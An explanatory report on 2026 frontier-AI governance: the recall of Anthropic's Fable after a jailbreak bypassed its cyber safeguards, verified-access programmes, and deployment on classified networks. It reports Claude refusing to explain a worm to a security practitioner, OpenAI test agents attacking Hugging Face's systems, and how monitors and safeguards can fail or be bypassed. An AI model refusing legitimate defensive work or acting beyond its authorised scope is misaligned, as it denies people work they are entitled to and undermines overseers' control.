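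Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official. Officials said Anthropic had been slow to respond and had not taken the request seriously enough. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic to expect this launch to be the first test of a new executive order, dated 2 June, which set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

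A source close to Anthropic disputed this, telling Fox Business that the first call contained only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Most of these sources were anonymous and all had a side to defend, so their accounts do not settle whether Anthropic was obstructive or just wanted to know what the problem was.

Anthropic checked whether other models could produce what Amazon had obtained from Fable. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

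Kimi K2.7 is the most important model in this comparison because its weights are open. Anyone could have obtained that demonstration from a downloaded copy of Kimi before the order and throughout the recall, so withdrawing Fable did not keep this particular ability from attackers.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though, and badly wanted its model back. The test also covered only what was in Amazon's report, so it can't show what an attacker might have got from the same technique with more effort. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic's version is more credible on this point because the Fox report gives no example of such an ability.

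Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable's original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This gives Anthropic some support and is awkward for the department, which had recalled the model while the original safeguards were in place. Still, strong safeguards can have a gap worth fixing, and the quotation comes from Anthropic, which benefits from it.

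A task that every model can do is too easy to distinguish them, and it doesn't show how they would perform on harder ones. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that the cyber abilities of Mythos-class models were oversold, although Tom's Hardware took it as support. Mythos Preview stood out on harder tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

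### Criticism of the recall

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the shutdown had not improved safety. Given the Kimi result, that is probably true of the ability in Amazon's report, but it is a harsh judgement of the decision itself, because officials had to act before anyone had finished checking. When a credible company reports that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model have failed, a government that can't tell within hours how bad the failure is might reasonably want a short pause.

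The rest of what happened is harder to defend. The recall of Fable lasted 18 days, although Anthropic had argued on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, and the jailbreak was no obvious reason for this, because it bypassed Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic had deliberately lifted for its Mythos partners. The government may have had separate worries about foreign access to Mythos, but the immediate effect was that the people the staged release was supposed to help lost a defensive tool.

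Other critics objected to the process. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, criticized the American government for having Fable disabled after a company complained, even though both the American and British governments had reviewed the model before its release. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any later administration could now use the same tool against a company it found inconvenient, without showing actual harm. It also expected other countries to see the recall as a reason to develop their own models.

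The suspicion of a political motive was plausible. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. These circumstances show why a private letter with no published standard behind it was a poor way to make the decision, even though they do not prove that politics caused the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It added that the standard applied to Fable would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone.

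Members of Congress made the same complaint. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) on 18 June described the order as a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the rules didn't require a review. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks.

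Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew what tools the department had if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. His statement suggests that companies were under some pressure to take part.

### The return of both models

Mythos came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards than the other version. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos, so the government could approve them from a list, which it couldn't do for the general public.

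On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another AI developer released its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. Anthropic had designed the stages of its own release in April, but by the end of June the government was helping to decide who got access first.

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review of the security concerns. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

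Tom's Hardware objected that the classifier recognises one technique but leaves the ability in the model, so it doesn't stop techniques that nobody has found yet. This is true of classifiers in general. Anthropic itself expects people to find more jailbreaks and hopes to make the serious ones slow and expensive enough to catch. The more lasting problem may be for programmers, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The ability it is meant to block is also available to anyone who downloads Kimi K2.7.

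Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could get hold of the technique

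Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, because the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the finding was. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of any significant jailbreak.

### The position in November

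Later models kept the basic design. Claude Opus 5 also passed flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 did. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model then judges whatever the probe flags. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8 even if what the user wrote is harmless.

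Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes one model in two configurations, and version 5.2 followed the same pattern on 9 November. In October, Project Glasswing's members moved to the verification programmes through which organisations now apply for Mythos.

By then the safeguards seemed to lower performance only slightly on at least some scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test in which agents carry out scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. But one benchmark can't show how well Fable would serve a working virologist, and Anthropic reports only the Mythos score on the cybersecurity tests.

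OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 ended with the full model available to everyone. Anthropic, by contrast, gave the public most of what Mythos can do but kept the cyber and biology abilities for approved users, with no date for their general release.

### What the head start achieved

The best evidence of what the restricted stage achieved is Anthropic's report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Several partners also told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten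 times faster, though some of Mozilla's increase might reflect a more thorough search.

Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, fixing flaws was much slower than finding them.

| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People, mostly at outside security firms, had assessed them | 1,752 |
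| The assessors confirmed a real flaw of any severity | 1,587 |
| The assessors confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

The rows don't form a perfect sequence because, at the maintainers' request, Anthropic reported some bugs before anyone had assessed them. About nine in ten of the assessed reports described a real flaw, though only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. Maintainers had fixed only about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

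Part of the reason is that most of these reports were recent, and software companies usually allow 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some fixes that maintainers made without an announcement. But it admits that fixing bugs is a bottleneck. Many maintainers are volunteers, a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Opus 4.7, which shows that much defensive work didn't require Mythos.

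The restricted stage was short for a job of this size. Fable came out nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, before the usual 90 days had passed for any flaw reported since then. This mattered less because Fable's safeguards withheld the cyber abilities from the public. Defenders needed to finish before a comparable model without such safeguards arrived. In June, Anthropic expected that to happen within 6 to 12 months.

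Nobody can say how many attacks the head start prevented, because that depends on which of these flaws criminals or spies would have found on their own, and when. Some may have already found a few and kept quiet. The partners' figure of 10,000 is also hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't break it down as it does the figures for open-source software, and it withholds the details of unfixed flaws to avoid helping attackers. Those details should become public as the fixes spread, and would at least show how serious the flaws were.

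The figures support a more modest claim. Defenders used Mythos to find hundreds of serious flaws in widely used software, including 271 in Firefox, before the public had any model of its class, and those flaws have been fixed. For flaws not yet fixed, the head start gave maintainers only a warning and some time.

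## Verified access to cyber and biology capabilities

Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing, but its later verification programmes, like a similar one at OpenAI, take applications. Applicants prove who they are and describe their work, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards on their accounts. These details give the provider some evidence of a user's purpose, which a classifier can only infer from the request.

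OpenAI was the first to open such a programme to individuals on a large scale. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) called its most cyber-capable reasoning model so far. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive variant for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

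### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two related requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. On default GPT-5.5, either the system flags the chat or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether the user's version has the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

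The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, builds the attack and breaks into a test machine.

The second request did not show whether the user owned the website. At the top level, OpenAI therefore depended more on checking customers beforehand, on monitoring, and on its rule that customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test. That rule is a legal limit, and the model could not verify that a customer had permission.

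Default GPT-5.5 required no special approval. For trusted access, OpenAI could ask applicants for proof of identity and details of their organisation, their planned security work and the account they would use. It also considered how much an applicant could strengthen broader cybersecurity. Approved users met fewer refusals when analysing malware or confirming vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, who faced stronger verification. It described these requirements only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the checks were.

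From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff signed in with a method that resists phishing, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake login page.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, the public model, and didn't intend it to be much better at hacking. An attacker who jailbroke the public model would therefore have gained much the same abilities, so vetting users of GPT-5.5-Cyber kept those abilities from attackers only as long as the public model's safeguards held.

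### GPT-6 Cyber and the narrower top level

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue covers most defensive work. Red also covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November. It seems considerably more capable than its predecessors, and more permissive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same research software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's cyber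 capabilities from High to Critical.

These comparisons are with the previous generation, so they don't separate the effect of security training from that of a better underlying model. If the extra ability came from the security training, an attacker couldn't get it by jailbreaking the public GPT-6 Astra, and keeping GPT-6 Cyber on a separate access list would be a firmer limit than a classifier.

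OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should reduce the risk of an agent moving from an authorised target to an unauthorised server. It offers less protection against users whose scope includes systems they have no right to test.

Even a Red customer needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. API requests must come from a designated project and an approved network address, so someone who stole a key would also have to route requests through the customer's network. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default at both tiers, and an administrator chooses which employees or projects can use them.

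The lower tier, Blue, also no longer covers the newest general models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so an independent researcher gets relaxed safeguards only on older models.

### Anthropic's cyber programme

Anthropic's programme originally had one level, which covered Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three levels, all of which include Mythos. *Cyber Verification Program* sets out Anthropic's terms in more detail than OpenAI gives for its own.

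| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses; developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though demand has slowed reviews |
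| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID, a description of their security work and a paid Claude plan. The higher tiers require evidence of competence and authority. For instance, a company's own attack-testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also document the company's security programme and show its skills through certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

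All three tiers cover Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with safeguards that vary by tier. None permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or physical damage.

In April, Axios contrasted OpenAI's plan for wide access with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. The contrast has since partly reversed. An independent researcher can now get Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards for defensive work, but can't normally get the equivalent for GPT-6.2.

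Neither company appears to have published how many people it has admitted or rejected, or how often verified users have abused their access. Anthropic did move the existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access. If most stayed, that tier alone began with around 200 organisations. Without figures on abuse, nobody outside the companies can judge whether the vetting is too lax or too strict.

### Biology

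Biologists have had to wait longer for access. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that Fable's safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than at the launch of Fable 5, but requests involving life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos with biology safeguards designed for research and all other safeguards left in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by August, and in November it was inviting life scientists to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Approval under the cyber program doesn't change the biology safeguards.

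OpenAI's biology programme accepts select institutions that have service agreements with the company. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can greatly hinder some researchers.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that biology needs verification more than it needs filters. Nobody can yet reliably predict the function of every biological design, so a filter may pass a new threat that doesn't resemble anything on its list. They propose that research institutions vouch for their own scientists, an idea borrowed from the rules that make banks check their customers.

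An institution that vouches for a scientist could add useful information, since it knows which lab the scientist works in and what the lab is studying. Vouching reduces the number of people who can ask for a dangerous design, but it doesn't make such a design easier to recognise. It would also make access harder for scientists who have no institution.

### What an identity check can establish

Some ordinary Claude users also have to prove their identity, either to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic asks individuals for an original government ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the images.

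These checks can show that a real person matches a document, or that a registered organisation exists. They also make a ban harder to evade, because a reseller can invent thousands of names much more easily than it can obtain thousands of matching passports and faces. The deterrent is limited for now because Anthropic verifies identity in only a few situations.

Documents don't show what a person intends to do, so a qualified security tester can pass every check and still attack a former employer. Verification also doesn't prove that the person now using an account is the one who passed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring.

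Much of Anthropic's cyber programme therefore aims to secure accounts after approval. Where Defense Access still allows API keys, they must expire within seven days. From 15 December, customers in that tier will need phishing-resistant logins and can no longer use long-lived keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had a stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day expiry would have limited them to one week at most, unless they could also get the replacement key.

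Resale is harder to stop by technical means because the legitimate customer takes part in it. Both companies forbid customers to pass on their access. Anthropic makes an exception for separately approved security firms, whose staff may use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished, reviewed work. A firm that let clients send their own requests would break its contract, but Anthropic could act only if it detected the breach.

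### Data retention as a condition of access

Anthropic retains data to notice attacks spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention on Opus and Sonnet as well as on Mythos-class models. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period.

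Many banks, hospitals and law firms have zero data retention agreements, and some have strict rules about who may read their records. In September, Anthropic announced a planned system for these customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff review the warnings, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations.

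This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them. It looks weaker if the customer's managers are responsible for the misuse, since they would receive the warning. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen in that case.

The system was still not generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations already exempt from retention can use the cyber programme without retention. Some vetted customers therefore have relaxed safeguards and no 30-day record, the combination the retention rule was supposed to prevent. Anthropic may know these customers well and so have reason to trust them, but this does not help it detect a stolen account.

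OpenAI approves trusted access and zero data retention separately. For GPT-6 Cyber, a customer with zero retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a policy on customer-held records a month before Anthropic introduced a similar one.

### Small defenders and poorer countries

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. This gives them influence over competition between security firms as well as over attackers. A large firm can spread the cost of certificates, audits and paperwork over many customers. OpenAI is also interested in applicants who can strengthen the wider field, which favours a security vendor over a small company that only wants to protect itself.

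The problem can affect ordinary work. A security practitioner writing in AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain part of a worm that targeted Claude Code, but Claude refused and linked to the verification programme. Anthropic now aims to answer applicants within two days, which would still be too slow during an attack.

A defender's location can also count against it. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. These concerns are sensible, but a hospital can't change its country's laws. Neither company appears to publish approvals by country, so the objection about poorer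 countries is based on the rules, not on evidence of who gets rejected.

Anthropic's strongest reply is that many defenders no longer need approval. Since version 5.1, anyone can use Fable to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Small testing firms without an industry accreditation can also qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and can document recent work.

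The companies also subsidise some defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits, largely for securing open-source software, and OpenAI offers selected open-source maintainers its code-scanning product. Fixes to open-source software help its users in every country, including those who could never pass a verification check. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes another Anthropic programme, worth up to $15 million, for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A small utility outside the United States could hire an approved security firm to use Claude on its behalf, if it can find and afford one.

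## Frontier models on classified and air-gapped government networks

Vetted customers of Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber still send their requests to servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. Armed forces and intelligence agencies often can't do this because their requests contain secrets, so they need a copy of the model inside their own networks.

An *air-gapped network* has no connection to the public internet. Staff carry new files in on checked media or pass them through tightly controlled transfer points. A *classified network* is one a government has approved for secret information. The United States has three main classification levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also rates its cloud networks by "impact level". Level 6 handles information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's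 *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term, covers more restricted data.

These networks are isolated to prevent leaks and intrusions. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that Microsoft used an air-gapped network because anything connected to the internet must be constantly defended against people probing it.

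Nobody built these networks to contain an AI, but an air gap does stop an agent from attacking strangers' computers over the internet, as OpenAI's test agents did to Hugging Face. It also keeps out strangers' emails with hidden instructions, although an imported document could still contain some. Early writers on AI boxing wanted to keep a dangerous system away from the world it might affect. A model on a military network shares that network with the people planning operations, so it could still affect the outside world through them.

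### Which models run on them, and since when

Government agencies at first used OpenAI's models by connecting from a separate government cloud to the commercial cloud where the models ran, as Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes. In May 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4 in an isolated top-secret cloud for the Pentagon, though officials had to wait for accreditation before using it. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that its OpenAI service was authorised for top-secret work (Microsoft, 2025). A later post said that the Pentagon had approved the service for secret information in early February (Microsoft, 2025).

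American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers. Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that Anthropic had modified the models to "refuse less" when they handle classified material.

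Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on servers that customers can install on their own premises and run without an internet connection. In May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose AI would run on Level 6 and Level 7 networks: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Some of them had not finalised their contracts, so the announcement doesn't show which models were already running. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September military users had ChatGPT and Grok in the Maven Smart System, a platform for military operations made by the software company Palantir.

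### How a model gets onto an isolated network

Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. Before anyone uses a new model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it themselves. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't supervise the tests.

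On an air-gapped network, the model's weights have to be stored on servers inside the network, because requests can't reach a model outside it. Claude is still a closed-weight model there, because the public can't download it, but Anthropic no longer controls the machines that run it.

The copy of a model installed on an isolated network stays as it was. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which goes through the same testing as the installed copy did, so users of these networks probably wait longer for new models than the public does.

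There is little public evidence about the tools these models have. Microsoft says its government platform includes search, content safety checks and software for building custom models. A model on an air-gapped network can't browse the live web, so its tools can reach only the data and programs on that network. In Maven, these presumably include a great deal of military data.

More is known about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. One official told Vincent in September that it offered no API access and no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. With a paid Claude account at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Access may differ between users, since Vincent's article also includes a Navy photograph of a July class on building agents. Classified systems could be better or worse equipped than GenAI.mil.

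### What the developer can no longer see or stop

The California court's order lists training, automated safeguards and a usage policy as the protections on the commercial version of Claude. Only the training works in much the same way on Claude Gov. A monitor gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy is only a legal limit, and Anthropic can't alter an installed model or shut it down.

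The customer therefore gains the powers that a developer normally has through its servers. Anthropic caught the espionage group that targeted organisations in Ukraine because the group was using Anthropic's own service. It would have no comparable way to notice an American agency using Claude Gov to spy on Americans. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide within hours in June, but it could not have recalled Claude Gov.

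The refusals trained into the model remain, but they are a weak defence against misuse such as mass surveillance. Anthropic reduced them for Claude Gov, and a single analyst's request doesn't show whether it is part of a surveillance programme. Anthropic also has some leverage because it can decline to supply the next model, and an old model soon falls behind newer ones.

### The dispute over permitted uses

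Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the terms allowed several uses that Anthropic's public terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. The restrictions caused no trouble for two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

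In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, extended the demand to the whole industry on 9 January 2026. His memo, quoted in AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

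Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that he was not second-guessing how it conducted operations. He also offered to help it move to another supplier.

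Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the same case on democratic grounds, arguing that accountable officials, not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war. This is a serious argument, since voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. It justifies choosing a different supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to punish Anthropic.

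Trust had also suffered when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

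On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a company as a danger to national security and shuts it out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower, covering only supplies for national security systems. On the morning of 4 March, the day the designation letter reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote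 that the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could degrade over time, and that it might contain backdoors. Most of these concerns don't apply to isolated deployments, because Anthropic has no access to an installed copy and the copy doesn't change on its own. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in California and eventually retreated from the claim about backdoors.

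The California court provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no basis for describing Anthropic as one. It also found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

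The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. This law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. It responded to Anthropic's point that it has no remote kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

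The majority had identified a real power that Anthropic kept, since a new model could arrive with behaviour that the Pentagon's tests miss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the two judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

But every developer that trains its own models has the same power, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. She thought the law targeted deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Her reading fits the facts better, because a supplier planning to secretly disable its product would have little reason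 to argue over the contract first.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The February ultimatum supports this, since Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting the term. But Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The refusal probably started the conflict, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

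Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

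### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic at the end of February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that the agreement's safeguards are better than those in Anthropic's original contract. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
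|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Mass domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons; high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" |
| Safety checks around the model | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic can't see | OpenAI runs its own checks and decides what they contain |
| The developer's staff | They supply the model and respond to feedback | OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved |
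| Basis for these claims | Facts undisputed in court | Mostly OpenAI's own account |

If OpenAI's account is accurate, a developer can monitor how its models are used on an isolated network by having cleared staff run classifiers inside it. OpenAI would then have limits it ran itself, while Anthropic had only a contract, and could enforce its terms much better.

OpenAI also permits only cloud deployment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* explains that this rules out running its models on devices in the field. The restriction makes it harder to build a model into a drone, although a model in a data centre could still send a drone instructions over a network.

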